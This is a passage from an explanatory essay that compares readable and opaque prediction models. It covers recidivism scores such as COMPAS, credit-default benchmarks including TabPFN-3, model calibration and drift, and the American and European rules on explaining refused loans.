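Both models gave much better probabilities than the internet participants did. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the person reoffended and 0 if not. Zero is a perfect score, and predicting 50% for everyone gives 0.25. When Bansak treated the share of participants who predicted reoffending as a probability, the crowd scored 0.240, while logistic regression scored about 0.21. The crowd was too confident and often voted almost unanimously for the wrong outcome.

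How algorithms compared with ordinary people also depended on the setting. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reproduced the original result but found that algorithms beat people on three other datasets. This finding supports using a formula but gives no reason to prefer a complicated or secret one.

### Rudin's rule and the Rashomon set

*Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, Rudin's statement for the US Senate, draws on results like these and proposes banning black-box models from decisions that deeply affect someone's life, unless nobody can build an equally accurate readable model. The ban would cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. Rudin would allow exceptions where a model is 100% accurate or people can easily check the result.

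She gives three arguments for readable models. They keep people accountable, because a doctor or judge does not have to trust an answer that nobody can examine. They are easier to correct. And for data in tables with uncertain outcomes, she argues, they are no less accurate. If that last claim is wrong, a court might have to choose between a prediction it can understand and a more accurate one.

A mathematical argument supports the third part. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, summarises work she did with Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr on the Rashomon set, which contains every model that performs almost as well as the best one. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In symbols, the set is:

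R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

F is the family of models considered, L(f) is the loss, or average error, of model f, f* is the best model in F, and θ is a small margin. In the Broward data, the seven-input regression had an error of 33.4% and COMPAS had 34.6%. If the regression were the best model in F and θ were 1.5 percentage points, both models would be in the set.

A large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Suppose one good model predicts risk from age with a very wiggly curve. If the set is large, it contains this curve and every curve close to it. Some of those are smoother, and the smoothest may be simple enough to print on a card. Because that curve is also in the set, it is almost as accurate as the wiggly one. If the set contains several such groups of nearby curves that do not overlap, it contains at least that many simple models.

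The argument works only if simple models can closely imitate the complex ones. Developers also can't use it to predict how simple the simplest good model will be, so someone still has to look for that model.

Noisy outcomes tend to enlarge the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one. If 60% of people with a given record reoffend, even the best possible model based on that record will be wrong about 40% of them. This randomness makes measured errors vary more from sample to sample, and complex models that fit the random part do worse on new data. Developers respond by restricting themselves to a simpler family of models, in which a larger share comes close to the best one.

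In Bansak's repeated tests, the accuracy of the same type of logistic regression varied by about five percentage points, depending mostly on which defendants happened to be in the test group. That is about four times the gap in accuracy between COMPAS and the seven-input model.

Even a small difference in accuracy can affect many people. Across a million defendants, one more percentage point of error means 10,000 more wrong predictions. If a readable model made more errors than a complex one, a court system would have to decide how many more it would accept before switching.

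### Breiman's trade-off

Leo Breiman, the statistician who named the Rashomon effect in a 2001 paper, drew a different conclusion about simplicity. In the passages that Rudin quotes, he wrote that the most accurate predictions generally require complex methods rather than simple, interpretable ones. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, while his own random forests were more accurate but harder to interpret. He called this conflict between accuracy and interpretability the Occam dilemma.

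Rudin replies that Breiman was probably thinking of cruder simple models. Breiman's examples included linear regression, in which the effect of age has to follow a straight line. Reoffending risk falls with age and then levels off, and an additive model can represent this and still be readable. Breiman's decision trees came from a 1984 algorithm that used rules of thumb and never searched for the best tree as a whole. Computers at the time could not have done much better, but current algorithms can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes.

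Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), raised a similar point with Breiman at the time. He described a readable scorecard that slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman thought this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

The pneumonia results fit Rudin's explanation, since the additive model beat a logistic regression with coarse age bands. The Broward results are even less favourable to Breiman's view, because a plain logistic regression almost matched gradient boosting. But one county's records and one set of patients cannot show what happens in most tabular problems, and Rudin's laboratory develops the methods she recommends.

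### Where the argument is weaker

Rudin does not extend the argument about noise to images and language. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so a model can approach perfect accuracy, and large neural networks dominate this work. She describes image networks that people can partly follow. One identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of typical examples and adding up the similarity scores. A person can see which parts the network matched, but the calculation of each similarity score is still too long to fit on a card.

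Some problems fall between her two groups. For example, a doctor might want to use a scan to predict whether a patient will become ill several years later. The input is an image, but the outcome is uncertain, so it isn't obvious which of her conclusions applies.

Readable models also take skill to build. Finding the best short tree or point system is a hard computational problem, and Rudin acknowledges that few AI researchers know the recent methods, which universities seldom teach. The work takes time from subject experts as well. On a project to predict manhole fires in New York, she found that complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could comment on the readable model, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem. A county court that buys its software may have neither kind of expert.

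Another problem is that equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* produced 350 nearly optimal logistic regressions from the Broward records, using six yes-or-no inputs. In theory, if two models were each right about 650 of 1,000 defendants and never wrong about the same person, they would disagree about 700. Models with similar inputs will normally disagree much less often. But a model that relies heavily on age might rate a 19-year-old with no record as high-risk, while one that relies on convictions might rate the same person as low-risk.

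A defence lawyer who can read the model can see that somebody made a choice, and can argue that it was a bad one. Readability does not determine which of these models a court should choose.

### A public score still needs checking

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a point score that judges in many American courts use for bail decisions. Its point system is public, so it avoids Loomis's objection. *The Problem with Risk Assessment Tools* (2017) still argued that the PSA could mislead judges, because it labels people as at risk of committing violence without giving the probability that they will.

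Suppose 8% of people with this label would be arrested for a violent crime before trial, compared with 3% of everyone else. The label would reflect a real difference, but 92 of every 100 people with it would not be arrested for a violent crime. A judge who took it to mean "dangerous" might jail most of them needlessly. *The Problem with Risk Assessment Tools* is an opinion piece and does not measure how often this happens. To find out, researchers would need to compare judges' decisions with and without the score, and the table of points would not help.

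Public scores also need checks for bias, as the dispute over COMPAS shows. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a higher-risk rating. Yet *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) showed that a given COMPAS score corresponded to about the same reoffending rate in both groups. Both findings can be true if the groups have different overall reoffending rates.

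In an invented example with two groups, 70% of people rated high-risk and 30% of those rated low-risk reoffend in each group. The first group has 600 high-risk and 400 low-risk members, and the second has 300 high-risk and 700 low-risk members.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who do not reoffend | 460 | 580 |
| Of these, rated high-risk | 180 | 90 |
| Share wrongly rated high-risk | 39% | 16% |

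This arithmetic depends on the ratings and the outcomes, so it applies equally to a ten-line scorecard and a neural network. People have to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and they can't settle that by reading the formula.

The outcome data can also be misleading, because courts record arrests and nobody observes every crime. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* therefore had to simulate the true rate of offending in its data, 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. If police arrest people more readily in some neighbourhoods for the same behaviour, a model trained on arrests will tend to overestimate the risk of people who live there. The asthma error arose in a similar way, because hospital records partly reflected how doctors had treated the patients. A doctor could recognise that error from general medical knowledge, but a judge reading a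 score's points has no similar way to tell how many crimes went unrecorded.

### Secret models and complex models

In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) classify COMPAS as opaque because access to it is restricted. Citing Rudin's earlier work, they note that COMPAS's documentation suggests it is not too complex to understand. They also argue that people can rely on a method they cannot follow if other methods independently check its results. The obvious check for COMPAS is to see who reoffends after release, but this is incomplete because nobody can observe what people in prison would have done if they had been free.

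Disclosure can work quickly when secrecy is the main problem. Rudin describes software that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse DNA mixed from several people. A federal judge ordered the office to disclose the source code, which exposed concerns about the software's accuracy, and the office eventually stopped using it. If the company's description of COMPAS is correct, a similar order in Wisconsin would have let an expert witness examine a formula with six inputs. A rule that based oversight on complexity alone would give that formula the least oversight, even though judges consult it when sentencing people who may go to prison.

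## Predicting loan defaults: what extra complexity gains and costs

Gradient boosting barely beat logistic regression at predicting who in Broward County would reoffend. Complexity might help more in lending, because a lender can have hundreds of thousands of past loans on file and even a slightly better ranking of applicants can be worth a lot of money. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues tested 33 prediction methods on 14 sets of loan records in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026). The sets ranged from 1,000 to 532,428 loans, with default rates from 6.7% to 40%.

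The most accurate method was TabPFN-3, a large neural network from Prior Labs. It is a pretrained tabular model, meaning it learned to make predictions from tables in general before any lender used it.

### How a pretrained model scores an applicant

A lender normally fits a model to its own records, which sets the weights of a logistic regression or grows the trees of a boosted model. Once fitted, the model no longer needs the records. TabPFN-3's developer instead trained it once, on artificial tables, and lenders use it without changing its weights.

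During that training, a program creates a rule that links some columns of a table to an outcome, generates a table that follows the rule, and hides the outcome in some of the rows. The network predicts the hidden outcomes from the rest of the table, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the errors. The first version of TabPFN trained on millions of such tables, each with a different rule.

To score an applicant, the lender gives the network a table of past loans and their outcomes, plus a row for the applicant with the outcome left blank. The network reads everything at once and returns a probability of default. In symbols, it estimates:

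p(y* | x*, D)

Here x* is the applicant's data, y* is the unknown outcome and D is the lender's table. The ideal answer is an average over all the rules that could have produced the table, with more weight on rules that fit it better.

Suppose the artificial tables followed only two rules, equally often. Borrowers like this applicant default 10% of the time under one rule and 30% under the other. The lender's table contains ten similar borrowers, three of whom defaulted. That result is about 4.6 times as likely under the 30% rule, so this rule gets 82% of the weight. The predicted chance of default is 0.82 × 30% + 0.18 × 10%, or about 26%.

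The lender's own records alone would give an estimate of 30%, and the two assumed rules lower it. With 100 similar borrowers and 30 defaults, the 10% rule would have almost no weight and the prediction would be practically 30%. Pretraining therefore matters most when a lender has few records, and it helps only if the artificial tables resemble real loans. TabPFN-3's training rewards predictions close to the ones this calculation would give, although the model does not literally list and weigh rules.

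TabPFN-3 is very different from a ten-line scorecard. It accepts up to a million rows with 200 columns, and any row can influence a prediction. A full explanation of one applicant's score would have to include the lender's whole table as well as the network.

### What the complexity gained

Baesens and colleagues divided each dataset into five parts and tested every method on each part after training it on the other four. They tuned the conventional methods for each dataset but did not tune TabPFN-3. They also ran two experiments without tuning any method, one using fewer loans from the larger datasets and one using fewer defaults. The table shows average AUCs. CatBoost, a type of gradient boosting, was the best conventional method.

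| Data | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 datasets | 0.764 | 0.750 | 0.715 |
| Cut down to 750 loans | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| Cut down to a 15% default rate | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| Cut down to a 0.25% default rate | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

On the full datasets, moving from logistic regression to gradient boosting improved performance more than twice as much as moving from gradient boosting to TabPFN-3. TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, a gradient boosting method, on 13 of the 14 datasets, but the gain may be too small to matter. A statistical analysis gave a 43% probability that the two methods were practically equivalent, meaning their scores were within 0.01 of each other.

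When the researchers chose a cut-off for each model, TabPFN-3 flagged 67% of the people who would default and wrongly flagged 29% of those who would repay. The rates were 66% and 31% for CatBoost, and 65% and 37% for logistic regression. If 220 of 1,000 applicants would default, a lender that rejected everyone flagged would turn away about 286 applicants who would have repaid with logistic regression, 238 with CatBoost and 227 with TabPFN-3.

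TabPFN-3 led CatBoost by 0.023 with 750 loans but by only 0.009 with 30,000, consistent with the two-rule example. Gradient boosting, which is not pretrained, lost most of its advantage over logistic regression when data were scarce, and did slightly worse than logistic regression at a default rate of 0.25%. These experiments used reduced versions of large datasets, so results may differ for portfolios that are naturally small or have few defaults.

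More complex models were not always more accurate. The original TabPFN averaged 0.703, below logistic regression, even though it works on the same principle as TabPFN-3.

The gains were larger on a related task, predicting what share of a defaulted loan the lender will lose. Across seven datasets, TabPFN-3 explained an average of 54% of the variation in these losses, compared with 49% for CatBoost and 34% for linear regression.

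### The cost: too few predicted defaults

TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points. Logistic regression was off by only 0.08 points. CatBoost tended to overestimate the rate by 1.27 points, though this varied between datasets.

Logistic regression has an advantage on this measure because the standard fitting method sets its baseline so that the predicted probabilities add up to the number of defaults in the training data. Baesens and colleagues split the loans at random, so the test loans defaulted at about the same rate as the training loans. In a recession the default rate would rise and this advantage could disappear.

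The low predictions matter little to a lender that approves the safest 70% of applicants, because it needs only the order of the scores. They are a bigger problem for a lender that approves everyone with a predicted risk below 10% or sets interest rates according to risk.

They matter most when a bank decides how much money to hold against losses. The expected loss on a loan is:

expected loss = probability of default × share lost after default × amount owed

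Suppose a bank has 10,000 loans of $10,000 each and loses half of the amount owed when a borrower defaults. If 22.1% of borrowers default, the benchmark average, the bank loses $11.05 million. If its model predicts a default rate 1.42 percentage points too low, the bank would expect to lose $10.34 million, which is $710,000 too little. Banks make provisions for expected losses and hold capital in case losses turn out worse. International rules let some banks calculate their required capital from their own default probabilities, so the same error could leave them with too little in both provisions and capital.

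The error is an average over the whole portfolio, so it doesn't mean TabPFN-3's individual probabilities were worse. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was the best of all 33 methods at 0.125, against 0.133 for CatBoost and 0.144 for logistic regression. A bank might therefore prefer to keep TabPFN-3 and correct its probabilities.

The correction is usually simple. The bank compares predictions with outcomes on loans not used to train the model, then fits a small formula that adjusts the predictions to match. For a portfolio like the average one in the benchmark, multiplying every borrower's predicted odds of default by about 1.1 would roughly close the gap without changing how borrowers are ranked. Many banks already have such a calibration step.

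This becomes difficult when defaults are rare, which is also when TabPFN-3's advantage in ranking is largest. A portfolio of 30,000 loans with a default rate of 0.25% has 75 defaults. Chance alone could easily have made that 60 or 90, so a bank would struggle to tell whether a model that predicts 65 is too optimistic. Baesens and colleagues leave open whether the usual corrections still work with so few defaults, and they do not know what causes the bias.

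### Could a readable model have done as well?

The benchmark may understate how well readable models perform, because none of its 33 methods was a generalized additive model, the type that matched or beat the opaque models on the pneumonia data. The benchmark also used a basic logistic regression that treated the effect of each numerical input as a straight line, whereas scorecard builders often divide inputs into bands.

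On the two hospital tasks in Caruana's study, the additive model with pairs beat logistic regression by 0.015 and 0.031. Gains of that size would close a third to two thirds of the gap between logistic regression and TabPFN-3. However, hospital records are a poor guide to loans, so someone would have to run the comparison on loan data.

Studies of other tabular data give some reason to expect interpretable models to predict well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, stated that most algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on such data, and singled out additive models as especially useful. But that study first appeared in 2024, before the pretrained models that now lead the credit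 benchmark.

Billa and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of readable methods, on 216 datasets. The choice of method mattered a great deal on the 137 datasets with numerical outcomes. The explainable boosting machine (a current version of the pneumonia team's additive model) and a method that searches for short equations did best, and plain linear models were near the bottom. Because the study compared readable methods only with one another, it does not measure how much accuracy a lender loses by avoiding opaque models.

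The other 79 datasets had yes-or-no outcomes, as loan default does. The explainable boosting machine performed slightly better on these, but most of the other methods were hard to rank. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict the best method for each dataset from features such as its size and the balance of its outcomes, but they largely failed for yes-or-no outcomes. A lender therefore has to try several readable models before it can claim that only an opaque one is accurate enough. Some readable models take much longer to train. One method for finding small, optimal decision trees took about 100 times as long as the standard method.

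### Loans and patients from later years

The credit benchmark mixed old and new loans at random, so it measured how well each model predicts defaults on loans like those it was trained on. Lenders use their models on future applicants, whose circumstances may differ. Lukas used records from LendingClub, an American online lending platform, to train several models on 75,088 loans from 2011 and 2012 and test them on 668,651 loans from 2015 and 2016.

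The most complex model was a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted for tables. Its AUC was 0.720 on the training loans and 0.681 on the later ones. Gradient boosting had a similar AUC on the training loans and dropped by 0.020 on the later ones, which would put it at about 0.70. A logistic regression with eight inputs improved by 0.020, to 0.694 or higher. On the later loans, the logistic regression therefore did better than the transformer and about as well as gradient boosting.

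The logistic regression may have been stable partly because some of its inputs depended on other people's models. One of its eight inputs was the borrower's FICO credit score, and another was the interest rate, which LendingClub set partly according to its own assessment of risk. If LendingClub updated that assessment as conditions changed, the regression would have received some of the update through the interest rate, even though the regression itself never changed.

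In his intensive-care data, by contrast, the complex model scored higher on later patients. The neural network fell from 0.954 in training to 0.760 on patients from 2017 to 2019, while logistic regression reached only 0.739. Lukas still considers logistic regression the better model because he judges models by their stability, but a hospital would have ranked those patients more accurately with the network.

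The comparison was also uneven because the network used all the available numerical inputs and the regression used nine, so some of the network's lead may come from extra information rather than complexity. One of those nine was the length of the stay in intensive care, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. A validator would probably reject that input for a model meant to guide treatment.

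Lukas's choice to judge models by stability also affects his broader survey of published results. He counts the simple model as the winner in eight of ten fields where conditions change. Those eight include intensive care, where the network ended ahead, and reoffending, where COMPAS and a two-input rule scored the same.

Stability still has some value. A hospital that expected the network to reach an AUC near 0.954 would have trusted it far too much, whereas the regression performed about as well as it had in training. But the hospital could correct that expectation by testing the network properly, without giving up its higher accuracy.

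Billa and colleagues' results also suggest that flexible models are not necessarily fragile. They deliberately tested readable models on data whose outcomes differed from those in the training data. When predicting numerical outcomes, decision trees and a regression with many polynomial terms fell in the rankings, but the explainable boosting machine, which is also flexible, stayed among the best.

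### When a linear model wins

In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) work out a simple case in which a linear model does better under new conditions. They split the true relationship between inputs and outcome into a linear part, ℓ, which stays the same under new conditions, and a nonlinear part, g, which may change. The nonlinear part contains the curves, thresholds and interactions that no linear model can represent.

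Suppose that both models learned perfectly from the old data. The linear model then predicts ℓ, and the flexible model predicts ℓ + g_old. The true relationship is now ℓ + g_new, so the average squared errors are:

linear error = ‖g_new‖² + noise

flexible error = ‖g_new − g_old‖² + noise

The symbol ‖g‖² means the average squared size of a pattern over all cases. The noise is the unpredictable part of the outcome and is the same for both models. Expanding the flexible model's error gives ‖g_new‖² − 2⟨g_old, g_new⟩ + ‖g_old‖² + noise, where ⟨g_old, g_new⟩ is the average product of the two patterns. Subtracting the linear model's error leaves:

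flexible error − linear error = ‖g_old‖² − 2⟨g_old, g_new⟩ = ‖g_old‖² × (1 − 2A)

The quantity A = ⟨g_old, g_new⟩ / ‖g_old‖² measures how much of the old nonlinear pattern carries over. If A is below one half, the difference is positive and the linear model performs better (Proposition 1).

For example, a lender might want to predict what percentage of each defaulted loan it will lose. A quarter of its loans are small, half are medium and a quarter are large. In the old data, losses were 10 percentage points above the linear prediction on small and large loans, and 10 points below it on medium loans. The flexible model learned this pattern, but the linear model could not. The table shows the squared errors, excluding noise, if the pattern shrinks but keeps its shape.

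| Overlap A | Pattern under new conditions | Linear model's error | Flexible model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 points above or below | 3² = 9 | 7² = 49 |
| 0.5 | 5 points above or below | 5² = 25 | 5² = 25 |
| 0.8 | 8 points above or below | 8² = 64 | 2² = 4 |

With an overlap of 0.3, the flexible model still adds or subtracts 10 points when it should add or subtract only 3, so it would be more accurate if it ignored the pattern. With an overlap of 0.8, ignoring the pattern would cause the larger error. The overlap is negative if the pattern reverses.

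Real models learn from limited data, so their estimates contain errors of their own. Under some further assumptions, the threshold becomes:

A < 1/2 + (V_F − V_L) / (2‖g_old‖²)

V_F and V_L are the average squared estimation errors of the flexible and linear models. If these were 30 and 10 in the example, where ‖g_old‖² is 100, the threshold would rise to 0.6. A flexible model often has the larger estimation error, especially when it is trained on few records, but careful fitting can keep that error small.

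Lin and colleagues suggest that nonlinear patterns can change because they stand in for something the data do not record. For example, a lender cannot see whether a borrower's job is secure, but a middling income combined with several recent credit inquiries might often indicate that it isn't. If a new price-comparison website then leads everyone to make more inquiries, the combination stops being informative, even though job security matters as much as before.

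The result assumes that the linear part stays the same. A change in that part would hurt both models, so the result doesn't show that linear models are generally safer. It also covers squared errors in numerical predictions, so it doesn't apply directly to AUCs or to whether a borrower defaults. Within those limits, it shows how the same kind of flexible model can be the better choice in one setting and the worse one in another. A lender can't calculate the overlap from old data alone, because it depends on future conditions.

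### Checks for a complex credit model

The most useful extra check is therefore a test on later data. A lender can train its models on older loans, hold out the most recent years, and see which model predicts defaults in those years best. Lukas recommends adopting the complex model only if it clearly beats a simple one on such a test. Nobody has yet published this comparison for TabPFN-3 on the credit benchmark, so its lead of 0.049 over logistic regression has been shown only for unchanged conditions.

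These tests are delayed because lenders need years to learn how their loans turn out. Lukas's sample of LendingClub loans ended in 2016, but he needed outcomes up to late 2018. Until then, a lender has to rely on checks of its applicants' characteristics.

Anyone who uses a model's predicted probabilities directly should check their calibration. A bank that uses TabPFN-3 only to rank applicants can treat this check as routine. If it uses the same network to decide how much capital to hold, it should first correct the predictions, then check them against actual defaults, overall and for separate groups of borrowers.

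A scorecard also needs both kinds of check, because linear relationships can change and a recession can make any model's default probabilities too low. A flexible model needs them more because it relies on more patterns that can stop holding. TabPFN-3 also lacks the property of logistic regression that keeps the average prediction close to the default rate in the training data.

The need for version control is more specific to pretrained models. A bank's logistic regression stays the same until the bank changes it, but a vendor can release new weights for a pretrained model at any time. The differences between versions can be large. On the credit benchmark, the average AUC was 0.703 for the original TabPFN, 0.740 for version 2, 0.757 for version 2.5 and 0.764 for version 3. An update that improves the average could still make predictions worse for a particular bank's borrowers, so the bank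 should keep using the version it tested until it has tested the new one.

The bank also has to control the table of past loans that it gives the network, because that table helps determine the predictions, as fitted weights do in an ordinary model. Adding last month's loans or removing old ones can change every applicant's score even if nobody rebuilds the model. Baesens and colleagues recommend recording the network's version, its settings and how the bank builds the table. They also say that even the order of the rows might affect predictions, and that researchers should measure how much.

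If many banks use the same network, an outside body could do some of this work for all of them by testing the network once for general weaknesses and publishing the results. Each bank would then test it on its own borrowers. But one flaw in a shared network could lead many banks to underestimate their losses at the same time, a risk that separate scorecards do not create.

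## Explaining a refused loan when the model is opaque

An American lender that refuses an application is legally required to tell the applicant why, whatever kind of model it uses. This is easy with a ten-line scorecard, because the lender can see how many points each line added. A lender that uses gradient boosting or a pretrained network usually has to rely on a post-hoc explanation, which may not match what the model did. Meeting the requirement may therefore cost more with an opaque model.

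### The American duty to give reasons

Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Legislators expected that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions, and that refused applicants would learn what was wrong with their credit, according to the Senate report quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. An applicant who knows the reason may also spot a mistake in her records.

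Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must match the factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender must include every principal reason, even one that looks odd, such as the age of the applicant's car. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she had moved too recently. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

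American law therefore requires an accurate list of factors, but not an account of how the model works. A lender with an opaque model can still struggle to produce that list. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular to the agencies that enforce the law, states that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if this leaves them unable to give accurate reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. An endnote adds that lenders must be able to check any post-hoc explanations they use, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

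A second circular, released by the bureau in 2023 and published in the Federal Register (2024), dealt with sample refusal letters that have a checklist of common reasons. If a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, the lender would probably break the law by ticking "insufficient projected income". A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped would need to give more detail than "purchasing history", such as the type of shop.

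### What still applies in late 2026

The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it gave the same general reasons for all of them, which were that it wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back enforcement. The *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, from the law firm Morgan Lewis, still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026.

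The Act and the notice requirement in Regulation B remain in force. The bureau amended the regulation effective July 21, 2026, but the three changes described in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) do not affect the notice requirement. The largest change removed the rule's references to disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice puts one group at a disadvantage.

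Lenders therefore no longer have an explicit warning, but they are still not exempt when they use complex models. The circulars were never binding, and they mostly applied existing text that makes no exception for such models. Enforcement has probably changed more than the law. Other federal regulators and the states can still act, but consumer groups doubt they will do enough. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reported a complaint by the group Better Markets that a federal bank regulator's AI guidance ignores the risk of algorithms refusing credit without clear reasons.

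From January 1, 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose that they used AI, show refused applicants all the data the AI used, and let them correct errors, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The rules extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

### The European right to an explanation

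European law requires more than a list of factors. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

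Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. It also gave her a score, which suggested that her credit was very good, but cited trade secrets and refused to disclose more. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had broken the law, but the company disclosed nothing further and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK then went to another court, which appointed an expert. The expert concluded that the company should hand over the data it had used, its formula, the value it had assigned to each of CK's factors, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also concluded that, to let CK check all this, the company should provide a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

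The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance on EU law, and the Court answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The judges held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation is meant to let them contest the decision, so it must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The judges added that a company must provide the explanation even if its calculations are complex.

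They also suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the Austrian court confirms that the score Dun & Bradstreet showed her differed from the one that led to her refusal, the company also has to explain the difference.

A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The judges ruled that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which had generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. In the Loomis case, by contrast, Wisconsin's justices approved the use of COMPAS without knowing how it worked.

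The European right covers only decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. The same court ruled in 2023 that a credit score from an outside company can count as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A decision might fall outside the rule if a loan officer seriously weighs other evidence.

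The judgment does not show that Dun & Bradstreet's model was complex. The expert's list, with a value for each factor and ranges that share the same value, sounds like a scorecard. CK's problem was that the company kept its method secret and appeared to have described it wrongly.

### One refusal on a scorecard

Suppose the lender refuses anyone with an estimated default risk of 45% or more. The applicant who scored 4 points on the ten-line FICO scorecard has an estimated risk of 58%, so the lender turns her down.

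Her external risk estimate of 68 added 4 points. She gained another point because only 90% of her accounts had never been delinquent, and she lost one because few of her accounts were instalment loans. Each point adds 0.327 to the logarithm of the odds of default, which starts at −0.981:

log-odds = −0.981 + 1.308 + 0.327 − 0.327 = 0.327

This converts to 58%. The calculation is exact, but it doesn't settle what the lender should write in the letter. Her use of revolving credit added no points, but if most people get 2 points off on that line, missing that deduction helps explain why she scored worse than they did.

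The reasons therefore depend on whom the lender compares her with. Under the CFPB's commentary, the lender may use either the average of all applicants or the average of those who only just qualified. The averages below are invented.

| Input | Her points | All applicants | Applicants who just qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| External risk estimate | 4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Revolving credit in use | 0 | −1.7 | −0.7 |
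| Accounts never delinquent | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Other four inputs | −1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Total | 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

High points mean high risk on this card, so the main reasons for her refusal are the inputs on which she scores furthest above the average. Compared with all applicants, she is 1.7 points higher on use of revolving credit and 1.4 higher on the external estimate, so revolving credit is the main reason. Compared with people who just qualified, the external estimate is the main reason, because she is 1.6 points higher on it and only 0.7 higher on revolving credit. A lender that listed three reasons would give the same three under either comparison, but a lender that listed only one would give a different reason depending on the comparison it used.

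The European style of explanation avoids this choice. If the applicant had used 37% of her revolving credit instead of half, her risk would have been 42% and the lender would have approved her. An external estimate of 71 would have had the same effect. A perfect payment record would have lowered her risk by only one point, to 50%, and the lender would still have refused her.

If the external estimate is a credit score, another American law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to list up to four key factors behind the score. Under the commentary, this list doesn't replace the lender's own reasons for refusing the loan.

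### The same refusal with a boosted model

Suppose the lender instead uses gradient boosting, which also gives the applicant a 58% risk. This model has no points to read off, so the lender might use SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. In game theory, Shapley values divide a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the payout is the difference between the applicant's prediction and a comparison applicant's.

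Suppose only the external estimate and the use of revolving credit differ between them. The average applicant has an external estimate of 72 and uses 30% of her revolving credit. The applicant who just qualified has a better estimate of 80 but uses 45%. The lender starts with one of these people and swaps in the refused applicant's values, running the model after each swap.

| Invented predictions | Starting from the average applicant | Starting from the one who just qualified |
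|---|---|---|
| No values swapped | 34% | 44% |
| Refused applicant's external estimate | 38% | 54% |
| Refused applicant's credit use | 50% | 46% |
| Both | 58% | 58% |

When the lender starts from the average applicant, swapping the external estimate first adds 4 percentage points (34% to 38%), and swapping it second adds 8 (50% to 58%). The estimate's Shapley value is the average of the two, 6 points. Credit use adds 16 points if swapped first and 20 if swapped second, so its Shapley value is 18. The two values add up to 24 points, the difference between 34% and 58%.

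With more inputs, the method averages over every order in which the lender could swap them. For input j out of n, the Shapley value is:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the prediction after swapping in the applicant's values for the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. With 20 inputs there are 524,288 sets for each input, so software uses shortcuts or sampling. It also usually averages over many comparison applicants instead of using one.

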